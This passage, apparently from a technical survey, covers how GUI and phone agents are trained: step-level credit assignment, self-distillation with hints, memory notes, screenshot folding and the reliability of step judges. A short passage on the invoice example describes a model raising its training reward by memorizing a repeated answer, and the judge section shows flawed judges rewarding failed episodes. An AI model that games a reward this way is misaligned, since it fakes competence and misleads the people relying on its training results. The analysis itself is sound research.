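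In the dark-mode example, A is the shortest success, so the trainer uses it as the reference. D matches A as far as the Display screen, so the trainer skips D's two correct steps and finds the fork where D changed the font size. C forks from A at Settings. At each fork, the trainer gives the model the failed rollout's context, including its history, and trains it to produce A's response. The model learns to tap the toggle where D changed the font size and to open Display where C left A's path. Training doesn't penalize D's correct steps or reinforce B's wrong turn, since B is neither the reference nor a failure.

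This raised the score from 73.2% to 81.0%, averaged over 64 runs, just above the 80.0% reported for people. GRPO and PPO, starting from the same model, levelled off at about 76%. The training tasks were variations on AndroidWorld's own tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how the agent would do on unfamiliar apps. Most of the improvement came from the earlier rounds of imitation. Still, the five-point lead over GRPO and PPO suggests that specific corrections were more useful than outcome rewards once the agent was fairly good.

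The method needs at least one success in the group, and it shares the weaknesses of other methods that match screens. If a mistake in the failed rollout deleted a file that the task needs, the teacher's response on a later, identical-looking screen may be wrong.

### A target for every token

The methods so far assign one reward or one correct response to each step, whereas on-policy self-distillation provides a signal for each token. The same model acts as student and teacher. The student responds to the ordinary context. The teacher is also given a hint, and assigns probabilities to the tokens in the student's response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the model learns to act as if it had the hint.

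Zhang and colleagues apply this to phone tasks in GUI-SD-v2. The agent works through a task on an emulator, and for every step Kimi-K3 writes one hint about what to do and another about what to remember. The loss for each kind of hint is

$$\mathcal L=\frac1{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal M}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_j^{\text{student}}\,\|\,p_j^{\text{teacher}}\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ at token $j$. For the first hint, $\mathcal M$ covers the agent's reasoning and action. For the second, it covers only the note the agent writes for later steps.

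In one incorrect response, the student gave the word "switch" a probability of 0.68, while the teacher gave it 0.43. Training would make that word less likely but barely change tokens to which both gave similar probabilities. A step-level advantage would make every token in the response less likely.

This works only if the model follows hints well, so Zhang and colleagues train that skill first. Kimi-K3 identifies mistakes in the agent's episodes and explains how to correct them. The agent then produces four responses with each explanation and four without it, and earns rewards for matching Kimi-K3's corrected action. Skipping this stage reduced the final AndroidWorld score from 67.2% to 55.2%.

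| | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 40.5% | 17.9% |
| Imitation of Kimi-K3 | 50.9% | 19.7% |
| GRPO, matching Kimi-K3's actions | 52.6% | 14.5% |
| Self-distillation with the correct action as hint | 50.0% | 13.7% |
| GUI-SD-v2 | 67.2% | 25.6% |

The third row from the bottom shows the single-step result from earlier, and the row below it shows that token-level targets alone don't explain the gain. The content of the hints matters. The AndroidWorld score fell to 51.7% when the agent got one general hint for the whole episode instead of one per step, and to 57.8% when Qwen3.5-Plus replaced Kimi-K3 as the source of hints. Much of what the agent learns is therefore Kimi-K3's knowledge of phones. Zhang and colleagues did not train a version on final outcomes, so their results don't show whether token-level targets beat outcome rewards.

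### Recorded routes and live exploration

Training methods are hard to compare fairly on real apps, because nobody has a complete map of the apps. *GUI Exploration Lab* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) introduces a simulated interface whose screens and links are all known. The screens form a tree up to seven levels deep, and each has "home" and "back" buttons. The other icons are obscure and have random names, so the model can't guess where they lead. Each task is to get from one numbered page to another.

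They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by supervised learning, by single-step reinforcement learning on prepared routes, and by multi-step reinforcement learning in the live simulation, with a reward of 1 for reaching the target page. They tested it on a separate branch of the tree, where supervised training had included the individual links but no routes of more than one link.

| | One attempt | Best of five attempts | Best of five, target seven clicks away |
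|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 14.3% | 20.9% | 1.3% |
| Single-step | 17.2% | 22.3% | 3.4% |
| Multi-step, live | 17.5% | 25.2% | 8.3% |

On a single attempt, live training was hardly better than single-step training on prepared routes. Single-step training did better when the target was up to four clicks away, and live training did better from five clicks onwards. The live agent also gained more from repeated attempts, which suggests that it had learned to explore. It did worse on familiar routes, scoring 67% in a test against prepared actions, compared with 98% for the single-step agent.

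Single-step training may look better here than it would on a phone, because a tree usually has one direct route to the target, so the reward seldom penalizes a good alternative. After further training on 24,000 samples from real interfaces, the three agents ranked in the same order on AndroidWorld, but the differences were small. They completed 15, 17 and 18 of the 116 tasks (12.9%, 14.7% and 15.5%).

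### What a recording leaves out

A recording shows the result of only one action on each screen. When the agent opens Network instead of Display, EMPO corrects the mistake before the agent can see its effect, and SOLAR-RL cuts the trajectory. Neither method can teach the recovery in rollout B unless an expert made the same mistake and went back. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't encounter pop-ups, slow-loading layouts or unusual workflows that are missing from the data.

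A recording also can't show whether an action the expert didn't take would have worked. Zhou and colleagues suggest using a learned model of which actions are valid instead of comparing actions with the expert's. Such a model could accept the swipe to quick settings, but like the judge in *PRO-CUA*, it would only predict whether the swipe works. An agent would have to try the swipe on a phone to confirm it.

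UI-Voyager and GUI-SD-v2 collect new episodes, so their agents do encounter the consequences of their own mistakes. But UI-Voyager can correct a step only with an action from one of its successful rollouts. GUI-SD-v2 can learn an action the agent has never tried, if Kimi-K3 suggests it. However, its distillation stage has no reward for completing the task, so the agent's later failure doesn't correct a wrong suggestion.

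## What is lost when old screenshots are dropped

Most screen agents see only part of their own episode because developers remove old screenshots to save memory and computation. The agent then loses anything it read in those screenshots but didn't write down. This makes the notes it writes for later steps important, and GUI-SD-v2 trains its agent partly on such notes.

Dropping old screenshots limits what the agent can do and changes what it can learn from a reward. Training makes an action more or less likely given what the agent could see when it acted. If the reason for the right action is no longer in view, the agent cannot learn to act on it, however the reward is divided among steps. Training can only reinforce saving the information at an earlier step.

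### The cost of keeping everything

A vision-language model converts each screenshot into tokens, with larger images producing more. In *Less is More* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), small phone screenshots took nearly 290 tokens each, while a past action written as text took about 20. Full-size desktop screenshots need far more. ARPO's agent accepted up to 15 images in a context of 64,000 tokens, which leaves a little over 4,000 tokens per step. At that rate, a 100-step episode would need more than 400,000 tokens.

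Computation also grows faster than the history, because doubling the number of tokens roughly quadruples the work done by attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. The machine has to store intermediate results for every token while the agent works, and training needs more memory to compute gradients. Group methods such as GRPO repeat this for 8 or 16 rollouts of each task.

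### What agents keep

DigiRL has one of the shortest histories, keeping only the last two screenshots. Later agents usually keep a few recent steps in full and some text about the earlier ones.

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes two kinds of memory. Working memory holds the most recent steps in full, including reasoning, actions and observations, while episodic memory holds compressed summaries of what the agent intended earlier and what happened. The model chooses what to do next based on both memories, the task and the latest screen.

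A summary takes much less space than a screenshot, but it keeps only the details its writer included. *STAMP* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes choosing those details an explicit part of a phone agent's job. At each step, the agent writes its reasoning, an action and a memory entry, which may be empty. It sees the last five screenshots and the full text from those steps. From older steps it keeps only the actions and memory entries, so anything it mentioned only in its reasoning is lost.

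BlueLM-GUI, a phone agent from vivo AI Lab, also takes the last five screenshots as input. It keeps the reasoning, actions and summaries from earlier steps, according to the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026).

Qwen-CUA keeps up to 20 screenshots and removes older ones in blocks of ten. At step 21, the software replaces the first ten screenshots with fixed text, leaving 11. Screenshots then accumulate until step 31, when it replaces the next ten. Each screenshot therefore remains visible for between 10 and 19 further steps. The agent's reasoning and actions stay in the conversation, and no second model has to write summaries.

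Folding in blocks saves computation because a server can reuse its earlier work on the start of a prompt as long as that part stays the same. An ordinary sliding window deletes an old screenshot at every step, so the server must reprocess everything after the deletion. With Qwen-CUA's method, steps 22 to 30 only add to the prompt from step 21.

| Agent | Recent steps | Older steps |
|---|---|---|
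| DigiRL | last two screenshots | no screenshots |
| UI-TARS-2 | several full steps | summaries |
| STAMP | last five screenshots with full text | actions and memory entries |
| BlueLM-GUI | last five screenshots | reasoning, actions and summaries |
| Qwen-CUA | up to 20 screenshots with full text | reasoning and actions |

These limits matter more in longer tasks. Qwen-CUA's typical episode on OSWorld-Verified ends before the first fold. Episodes on OSWorld 2.0 average 219 turns, and in an episode of that length, each screenshot stays in context for less than a tenth of the time. Text alone can also be too long for a single training sample, which could hold 144,000 tokens. The agent wrote about 245,000 tokens per task on average on OSWorld 2.0.

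### An invoice number

An example with invented figures shows how a missing screenshot affects credit. It is an argument about how training works, not an experimental finding.

Suppose an agent sees only the last five screenshots. At step 3 it opens an email with the invoice number 4471, and at step 12 it has to type that number into an accounting program. By then it can see only the screenshots from steps 8 to 12. The program shows ten open invoices, so if the agent didn't write the number down, it has a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly.

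If one rollout in a group of eight guesses correctly, GRPO gives its steps an advantage of $+2.65$. Training then reinforces typing 4471 at a point where nothing in view supports it. If the invoice number changes from task to task, this reinforcement is noise, because every guess is right one time in ten and its average advantage is zero. But if the trainer repeats the same task with the same number, the model can memorize the answer, which raises its training reward without helping it with the next invoice.

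Now suppose the agent sometimes writes the number down at step 3, and the note stays in its text history:

| Choice at the email | Share of rollouts | Success rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| writes the number down | 20% | 90% | +0.64 |
| moves on without a note | 80% | 10% | −0.16 |

The value at the email is $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1=0.26$, which gives the advantages in the last column. In 100 rollouts, 18 succeed with a note and 8 succeed by guessing. Notes appear in 69% of the successes but only 20% of the rollouts, so even outcome-only training makes notes more common on average. The eight lucky guesses get the same credit as the notes, which slows learning. If the agent never writes a note, training can't reinforce note-writing.

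A critic can speed this up, but only if its input includes the note. If the episode ends at step 12, DigiRL's formula weights the final outcome by only $0.5^9 \approx 0.002$ at step 3, so nearly all the credit has to come from a rise in the critic's estimate. A critic that takes the agent's text as input could raise its estimate from 0.26 to 0.9 as soon as the note appears. With only screenshots as input, it would have no basis for changing its estimate, and DigiRL's filter would discard the step.

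Judges have a similar problem. At step 12, a judge can't tell whether 4471 is the right number unless it sees the email from step 3. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* describes a judge that checks a list of conditions, each tied to a particular screenshot, and accepts an episode only if all of them hold. The earlier judge gave one overall verdict. An agent trained with the new judge scored 77.4% on MobileGUI-VBench, vivo's own test on real phones, compared with 72.5% for an agent trained with the old one. But the new judge also assessed each episode five times and applied stricter rules, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of screenshots contributed.

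### Rewarding the note itself

A trainer can also reward the note directly. In STAMP's simulated phone environments, the software that generates a task decides which information the agent must remember, when it appears and when the agent will need it. The trainer therefore knows in advance what a good memory entry should contain. The reward for a rollout $\tau$ is

$$r(\tau)=r_{\text{task}}(\tau)+r_{\text{fmt}}(\tau)+0.3\,\Gamma(\tau),$$

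where $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is $-0.3$ if the output has the wrong format and 0 otherwise. A judge model sets $\Gamma$ to 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on whether the agent's entries contain all, some or too little of the required information.

In the invoice example, a success with a note earns 1.3 and a lucky guess earns 1. A failure earns 0.3 with a note and 0 without one. The trainer can distinguish successes with notes from lucky guesses, and it can still reinforce notes when every rollout fails. But the reward covers the whole rollout, so it doesn't identify the step where the agent wrote the note.

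Wang and colleagues first trained an eight-billion-parameter agent on 4,194 successful trajectories labeled with what to remember. Because few steps require a memory entry, they gave those steps extra weight. They then trained the agent with reinforcement learning in 356 simulated environments. The table gives single-attempt success rates on three sets of memory-heavy tasks. The last column shows how much of the required information the agent recorded in Memory-World, their own benchmark.

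| | AndroidWorld-M | MemGUI-Bench | Memory-World | Information recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.3% | 19.7% | 44.9% | 55.9% |
| After supervised training | 25.7% | 21.0% | 74.3% | 77.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30.8% | 23.4% | 75.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the gain came from supervised training, which trains the agent directly on what to write and when. Reinforcement learning added one point on Memory-World. The five-point gain on AndroidWorld-M is only two more successes, because the test has 13 tasks, each in three versions. Rewards may still teach an agent to take notes, but this agent had mostly learned to do so before they were introduced.

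Notes also help only if the agent acts on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model from Anthropic, recorded 95.2% of the required information on Memory-World but completed only 59.1% of the tasks. STAMP's agent completed more tasks despite recording less of the information, but it had been trained in simulated apps like those in the test.

### Identical screens, different progress

Dropping screenshots can also hide how much of the task the agent has completed. Suppose the task is to log exactly three glasses of water in a health app. Each entry takes one tap, and the app shows the same screen afterwards, with no running total. An agent that sees only the last two screenshots receives the same input after the first, second and third entries, so its probability of stopping is the same each time.

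To succeed, it must continue twice and then stop, which happens with probability

$$p(1-p)^2.$$

The success rate is highest at $p=1/3$, where it equals $4/27$, or about 15%. No training method can do better with this input, however accurately it assigns credit. An agent that could count its entries could succeed every time.

A critic with the same two screenshots can't track progress either. With $p=1/3$, the true chance of success is 15% after the first entry, 22% after the second, 33% after the third and zero after a fourth. The critic has to give all these situations the same value, so its estimate doesn't rise with progress from the first entry to the third or fall after the mistaken fourth.

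This conclusion also comes from reasoning rather than from an experiment. Keeping past actions as text is a simple fix here, since the agent can then count its taps. It wouldn't help with the invoice, because 4471 doesn't appear in any action until the agent types it. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization* groups visits by the steps that preceded them, which lets a trainer compare the water entries more fairly. But an agent that can't see those steps still can't act on the difference.

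### Slicing a long episode

A long episode has to fit into memory during training as well as in use. Simply cutting Qwen-CUA's training episodes off at the token limit would have removed the steps that finish the task. The slices that *Qwen-CUA* describes avoid this by folding older screenshots in the same way as when the agent is in use. Applied to a 45-step episode, the folding rule gives four slices:

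| Slice | Screenshots folded | Screenshots in view | Steps trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1–20 | 1–20 |
| 2 | 1–10 | 11–30 | 21–30 |
| 3 | 1–20 | 21–40 | 31–40 |
| 4 | 1–30 | 31–45 | 41–45 |

(Training applies a limit of 144,000 tokens instead of 20 images, so the actual slices may begin and end elsewhere.)

Each slice gets the episode's final reward, so slicing determines the model's context for each action but doesn't separate good steps from bad ones. The loss covers only the reasoning and actions that the model wrote in the active part of the slice. The instruction, screenshots and folded steps serve only as context.

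Training needs to fold screenshots the same way as actual use, because an action's probability depends on what the model can see. Suppose the agent guessed an invoice number with probability 0.1 after the screenshot showing it had been dropped. If the training sample included that screenshot, the same model might give the number a probability of 0.99. The ratio $\rho$ would then be 9.9 before the model had changed. Qwen-CUA's soft gate would reduce the token's weight to about 0.0005, so the model would learn almost nothing from it. The trainer could avoid this by recalculating the original probability with the screenshot present, but it would then be teaching the agent to copy the number from an image it won't have when it is used.

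Slicing can also give long episodes too much weight. For example, a group might contain a 15-step success with an advantage of $+1$ and a 45-step failure with an advantage of $-1$. The success produces one slice and the failure produces four, so if the trainer averages over slices, four-fifths of the training samples come from the failure.

The way each slice is averaged also matters. If the trainer divides the loss by the number of steps in the slice, each of the failed episode's last five steps counts four times as much as each of its first 20. That would be a crude form of step-level credit, determined only by where the slices end.

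These problems follow from the arithmetic, and Qwen-CUA's developers do not report them. Their stated objective avoids both by dividing by the number of tokens the model wrote in the whole episode, so splitting the episode doesn't change any step's weight. They say slicing reuses the final reward more densely because one episode supplies several training samples. But the slices share one outcome, so they provide much less evidence about which actions work than four separate rollouts would.

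### What longer histories add

Chen and colleagues measured how much past screens help in a pilot experiment for *Less is More*. They trained a two-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded tasks from Android in the Wild, giving it different amounts of history. The table gives the share of recorded steps the model got right and the computation it needed, in trillions of operations.

| What the model saw | Tokens | Computation | Steps correct |
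|---|---|---|---|
| Current screen | 327 | 2.45 | 62.5% |
| Current screen and four past actions | 408 | 2.70 | 66.0% |
| Current screen and four past actions with their screens | 1,551 | 11.90 | 69.0% |
| Half of the current screen and four past actions | 408 | 2.70 | 68.8% |

Past actions added 3.5 points with little extra computation. Past screens added another three points but required more than four times as much computation. In the last row, showing the model only the half of the current screen that contained the correct click raised its score almost as much as adding four past screens, which suggests that distraction is as much of a problem as missing history. An agent in use can't crop the screen this way because the correct click isn't known in advance.

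Testing steps individually can hide how much harm a missing screenshot does. In the 12-step invoice task, an agent that gets every step right except typing the number would have 92% step accuracy but fail the task. A three-point gain in step accuracy could therefore matter a lot on tasks that depend on memory and very little on the rest.

The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* gives success rates for whole tasks instead. It compares four kinds of history in three separate pairs:

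| Change in what the agent saw | Gain in success rate |
|---|---|
| From the current screen to the last five screens | +1.1 points |
| From five screens to five screens with summaries of earlier steps | +2.8 points |
| From those summaries to summaries with full reasoning and actions | +2.7 points |

The pairs had different baselines, so the gains can't be added together or placed on a single scale. Within their own pairs, both additions of text helped more than the four extra screenshots. The developers attribute this to pixels being a poor record of what the agent has already tried and how much it has finished. This fits the water example, where more screenshots of the same screen wouldn't help unless the agent could see all of its entries.

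A gain of 1.1 points is still weak evidence against keeping screenshots. On a 150-task test, the size of MobileGUI-VBench, it amounts to fewer than two tasks. Five screenshots also cover half or more of a ten-step task, so the comparison doesn't show what 20 screenshots would add to a 200-step task. The report does not specify whether the developers trained these pairs by imitation or by reinforcement learning, so we can't attribute the gains to better credit assignment.

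### Changing the history without retraining

Some experiments vary how much history a trained model receives while keeping its parameters fixed. In *HiconAgent*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a model zero, one or two past steps and collected eight responses to each training example at each length. They scored each response by comparing it with a recorded action. The best length varied between examples, and a shorter history sometimes earned a clearly higher reward.

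Part of this variation is probably chance. Zhou and colleagues ignored examples whose average rewards differed by less than 0.05, but an average of eight responses is much less precise than that. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, for instance, the standard error of each average is 0.18.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Token Pruning for Efficient High-Resolution GUI Agents*, found that models gave most of their attention to the last one or two screenshots in the history. Their method, GUIPruner, therefore shrinks older screenshots instead of removing them. If there are $T$ past screenshots, the one from $k$ steps ago gets a share of the available tokens in proportion to

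$$w_k=\gamma+(1-\gamma)\frac{T-k}{T-1},$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the relative share of the oldest. Suppose there are four past screenshots, $\gamma$ is 0.25, and the method may keep 40% of their tokens. The newest gets 64% of its original tokens and the oldest gets 16%. Since the number of tokens depends on the area of the image, the newest shrinks to 80% of its original height and width, and the oldest to 40%.

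GUIPruner also removes parts of the current screenshot. With a two-billion-parameter model, it kept more than 94% of the original performance and reduced computation by a factor of 3.4, without retraining. But an old screen can be important even if it receives little attention on average. The email in the invoice example matters at only one step, so its average attention would be low, and the number in it might be unreadable at 40% of the original size.

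Experiments that drop old screenshots without retraining the agent can't show how it would adapt to losing them. A model that has always had its old screenshots gains little from writing notes, so removing the screenshots may hurt it more than it would hurt an agent that learned to work without them. A model trained on short histories may also not benefit from longer ones until it has had some training on them.

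### Retraining with reinforcement learning

Few studies change the history an agent sees and then retrain the agent with reinforcement learning. Of the studies discussed here, only *HiconAgent* clearly does this. It rewards the agent for matching recorded actions rather than for completing tasks, and the agent sees at most two past steps.

Zhou and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 examples. For each example, the model produces eight responses, and the trainer varies how much history it sees for each. At training step $u$, the probability of giving it $\tau$ past steps is

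$$P(\tau\mid u)=\frac{e^{\lambda(u)\tau}}{1+e^{\lambda(u)}+e^{2\lambda(u)}},\qquad\tau\in\{0,1,2\}.$$

At the start, $\lambda$ is near zero, so all three history lengths are about equally likely. As $\lambda$ rises, the trainer chooses the longest history more often, and at $\lambda=1$ the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%, from shortest to longest. GRPO compares all eight responses, then updates the model as if it had seen two past steps each time. A good response found with a short history can therefore teach the model what to do with a longer history.

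Sampling responses with three different history lengths but using the full history for every update deliberately breaks the rule that training and sampling should use the same history. When the three lengths remained equally likely throughout training, the model's responses to short histories became relatively worse. Its step accuracy on AndroidControl was 50.5%, compared with 51.0% without varied histories. Using each response's own history for its update raised accuracy to 51.6% but increased training time from 17 hours to 30. Gradually favouring longer histories during sampling gave 52.4% in 17 hours.

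The other part of the method removes past screenshots partway through the model's computation. Zhou and colleagues first trained a 36-layer model with two past steps, then tested the effect of deleting parts of the history after a given layer. In the early layers, deleting past actions did more damage than deleting past screenshots. They concluded that the model stores useful details from each screenshot in its representation of the action beside it, and that later layers get those details from there.

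HiconAgent therefore deletes past screenshots after the sixth layer and keeps the past actions. During training, a second pass through the same model keeps both. The two passes share the same sampled responses and advantages, and an additional loss trains the shortened pass to predict more like the full one. The table shows step accuracy as Zhou and colleagues added each part, with past screenshots deleted in every case.

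| | AndroidControl | Android in the Wild | GUI-Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the shortened pass alone | 44.9% | 45.6% | 43.2% |
| Adding the full pass | 48.7% | 49.2% | 47.1% |
| Pulling the two passes together | 51.0% | 50.8% | 48.7% |
| Varying the history during sampling | 52.4% | 51.9% | 50.1% |

Deleting past screenshots after layer six lowered step accuracy from 52.3% to 47.3% in a finished model trained with full histories. HiconAgent, which was trained with the same deletion and with guidance from a pass that kept the old screenshots, scored 52.4% without them. The guidance was needed, since GRPO on the shortened pass alone reached only 44.9%.

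HiconAgent outperformed GUI-R1-7B, a larger agent that is given no past screenshots, on GUI-Odyssey (50.1% against 38.8%). The two were close on AndroidControl, and GUI-R1-7B did better on Android in the Wild (55.3% against 51.9%). HiconAgent uses about 29% less computation than a model of the same size that keeps its screenshots. The 60% reduction that Zhou and colleagues report is relative to a seven-billion-parameter model.

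The action that declares a task finished was among the actions whose accuracy improved most. An agent can often choose a click from the current screen alone, but deciding when to stop may require knowing what it has already done.

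## Whether step scores can be trusted

A trainer can score a step using a critic, a judge or a comparison with an expert's recording. The trainer then needs something to check the score against to find out whether it is right.

The most direct check is the experiment described earlier for the Settings screen: return to the same state, try the original action and an alternative many times each, and count the successes. The difference in success rate is the credit due to the original action. Zhang writes it as

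$$\Delta(q;\rho)=\mathbb E\big[R(\tau^{a})-R(\tau^{a'})\;\big|\;z,\;a'\sim q,\;\rho\big].$$

Here $z$ is the restored state, including anything hidden that affects what happens next, $a$ is the original action, and $a'$ is an alternative drawn from a chosen distribution $q$. The protocol $\rho$ specifies which policy finishes the episode, how many steps it has, and who checks the result. Zhang shows that if both branches start from the same state and follow the same protocol, the average difference is an unbiased estimate of this quantity.

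A step's credit depends on the alternative it is compared with. In the earlier example with invented figures, the agent succeeds 80% of the time after opening Display and 30% after opening Network. Opening Display gets a credit of $+0.5$ compared with opening Network, but only $+0.2$ compared with the agent's usual mixture of the two, which is the advantage that policy gradients use. The credit also depends on the policy that finishes the episode. An expert with plenty of steps left would back out of Network and succeed either way, so the credit would be zero.

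Each pair of continuations in this example has a standard deviation of about 0.6, so reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 37 pairs. That is too many to run for every step of every rollout, but a developer could run them for a sample of steps.

The trainer has to restore the agent's notes and other input along with the machine. Virtual-machine snapshots and phone checkpoints allow this only in an environment the trainer controls. Restored machines can still behave differently between runs, so Zhang recommends repeating the same action from the same checkpoint to measure this variation. If two batches of runs that both begin with "open Display" differ by ten points, a ten-point gap between Display and Network is weak evidence that one is the better choice.

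### When a log can't settle the sign

Stored episodes cost much less than restarts, but they can leave open whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a small counterexample, which is easier to follow with phones. Suppose half the phones are old and half are new, and the log doesn't record which is which. Someone who can see the phone always opens Settings on old ones and swipes down to quick settings on new ones, and always succeeds. Either of these worlds would produce that log:

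| | Old phones | New phones | Settings compared with swiping |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | only Settings works | both work | +0.5 |
| World 2 | both work | only swiping works | −0.5 |

In both worlds, the log contains the same history, an even split between the two actions, and only successes. More data of this kind wouldn't help distinguish them, so someone would have to try Settings on a new phone.

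The problem arises because the choice depended on something missing from the log. If a log records everything the agent saw, only chance decides which action the agent takes in a given situation, so a trainer can compare the results of actions the agent has tried often enough. This is why REINFORCE is still correct on average. The problem returns when a method compares steps using less information than the agent had, for example by matching screens while ignoring the agent's notes.

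Critics and judges predict a step's effect from past episodes or general knowledge, without testing it. Zhang treats their scores as proxies until someone has checked them against restarts or other suitable continuations of the episode. Training on a proxy may still produce a good agent, but that wouldn't show that the scores are accurate.

### How often judges agree with people

Tests of step judges for screen agents commonly use human labels instead of restarts. *OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced OS-Critic Bench, a set of 738 proposed actions on phone, web and desktop screens. Experts marked whether each action advanced the task, and accepted valid actions that differed from the original recording.

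GPT-5 agreed with the experts most often, at 68.2%, where random guessing would give 50%. Wu and colleagues' own seven-billion-parameter judge, OS-Oracle-7B, scored 68.0%, while GPT-4o scored 62.2% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 57.5%. These results date from December 2025, and newer models may do better. At 68% accuracy, a judge would get about six steps wrong in a 20-step episode.

OS-Oracle-7B learned from 310,000 examples. Wu and colleagues made bad actions by altering good ones from recordings, for instance moving a click to the wrong button, typing before selecting a text field, or stopping too early. A judge trained on another model's labels can learn that model's errors. In a smaller experiment, training on the artificial mistakes raised a judge's accuracy from 58.3% to 60.0%, while training on actions GPT-4o had labelled as mistakes lowered it to 55.4%.

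Even a perfect score on this benchmark wouldn't guarantee correct credit. Suppose an agent can navigate menus but usually mistypes searches. An expert would mark a tap on the search box as correct, but the tap lowers this agent's chance of success.

### Gathering more evidence

Some of the judges' errors come from not looking closely enough. *GUI-PRA* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that approves a completed form although the agent never pressed "Save". The paper's own judge first writes down what it needs to verify, using principles that a stronger model extracted from earlier successes and failures. It then uses tools to map the layout, point to an element or zoom in on a checkbox until it has enough evidence for a verdict.

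Xiong and colleagues used the judge to choose among the agent's proposed actions, without training the agent. The same model served as both agent and judge. The first four rows below give success rates, and the last two give agreement with human labels on the phone tasks in OS-Critic Bench.

| | No judge | Ordinary judge | Judge with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.3% | 19.8% | 24.6% |
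| AndroidWorld, Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.6% | 49.6% | 54.7% |
| MobileMiniWoB++, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.1% | 45.7% | 53.3% |
| MobileMiniWoB++, Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.8% | 59.8% | 65.2% |
| Agreement, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | | 58.5% | 59.1% |
| Agreement, Qwen3-VL-8B | | 63.2% | 64.3% |

The tools raised success rates by about five to eight points over the ordinary judge, but improved agreement by only about one point. Hard AndroidWorld tasks benefited little, probably because a judge can't choose a good action that the agent never proposes.

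Zooming in doesn't help when the evidence is on an earlier screen. Hao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *StainFlow*, track the things a task depends on, such as a file or a name, through the whole episode. Each one has a "stain" between 0 and 1, which they update at every step:

$$s_t=b_tc_t+(1-b_t)\gamma s_{t-1}.$$

If the item is visible, $b_t$ is 1 and the stain equals $c_t$, the model's confidence that it has recognised the item. Otherwise, $b_t$ is 0 and the stain is multiplied by $\gamma$, which is 0.8 for persistent items such as an open app and 0.5 for the rest.

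In the earlier invoice example, the number 4471 appears in an email at step 3 and the agent types it at step 12. With perfect recognition, its stain is 1 at step 3, fades to 0.004 by step 11 and jumps back to 1 at step 12. The method marks step 12 for checking because of the jump. Because the stain is also high at step 3, the method shows the judge the email too, so the judge can compare the number in it with the one the agent typed.

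Hao and colleagues found that the evidence for a step usually spanned more than ten steps on desktops and phones, while a window of one step on either side spans two. Their measure may overstate the distance because it counts every step that the method links, and with the reported settings even a fading stain is enough to create a link.

### Agreement is different from usefulness

Judges that agree with people at similar rates can differ greatly in usefulness, and one that agrees fairly often can still do harm. Wu and colleagues let judges veto UI-TARS-1.5-7B's proposed actions on OSWorld and AndroidWorld. With OS-Oracle-7B as the judge, the agent's OSWorld score rose from 29.2% to 31.0%. GPT-4o was only six points less accurate on the benchmark, but it tended to make the agent worse.

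The kind of errors a judge makes matters as much as how many it makes. Suppose a judge errs at random on 32% of good actions and 32% of bad ones. It approves 68% of the good actions and 32% of the bad ones, so good actions still score higher on average, by 0.36 rather than the 1 a perfect judge would give. Training is slower but still favors good actions. If the judge always approves one particular wrong action, training can teach the agent that action, even if the judge's overall accuracy is higher.

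Training an agent on the scores tests their usefulness more directly. Hao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-VL-8B, adding scores from several judges to the outcome reward. One judge was based on *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which picks out milestones in a finished episode and checks each one. GUI-Critic-R1 is an earlier judge of single actions. The last column shows how much higher the average step score was in successful episodes than in failed ones.

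| Step scores | Size of judging model | AndroidWorld | Gap in step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, outcome only | | 54.3% | |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 7B | 56.0% | 0.28 |
| ADMIRE | 9B | 56.9% | 0.16 |
| ADMIRE | 27B | 57.8% | 0.22 |
| OS-Themis | 9B | 58.6% | 0.14 |
| OS-Themis | 27B | 60.3% | 0.09 |
| StainFlow | 9B | 60.3% | 0.37 |
| StainFlow | 27B | 62.3% | 0.42 |

Every judge improved on outcome rewards alone, though some by only two or three tasks. Hao and colleagues interpret a larger gap as better separation of real progress from irrelevant actions. Their results give reason to doubt this, because OS-Themis had the smallest gaps but trained better agents than ADMIRE or GUI-Critic-R1. Scoring every step with the final outcome would produce the largest possible gap, 1, without identifying which steps were good.

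The training results have limits too. StainFlow beat OS-Themis by only about two tasks with either judging model, and the training tasks were variations on AndroidWorld's own tasks.

### When half the rewarded episodes are failures

Most of these methods also use a final reward, and on open-ended tasks a model may have to provide that as well. How much its mistakes matter depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of episodes, and a judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. In 1,000 episodes, it accepts 90 of the 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures, so half of the rewarded episodes are failures. The same judge looks very different at other success rates:

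| True success rate | Share of rewarded episodes that are failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 3% |

Benchmarks with equal numbers of successes and failures can make a judge look safer than it would be early in training, when most episodes fail. Li and colleagues tested judges on 1,409 episodes, about half of them successful. With Qwen3-VL-235B as the underlying model, 92.8% of the episodes that the judge OS-Themis accepted were real successes (its precision), and it accepted 82.3% of all successes (its recall). It therefore accepted about 6% of failures. If it accepted successes and failures at the same rates for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, about 41% of the episodes it rewarded would be failures.

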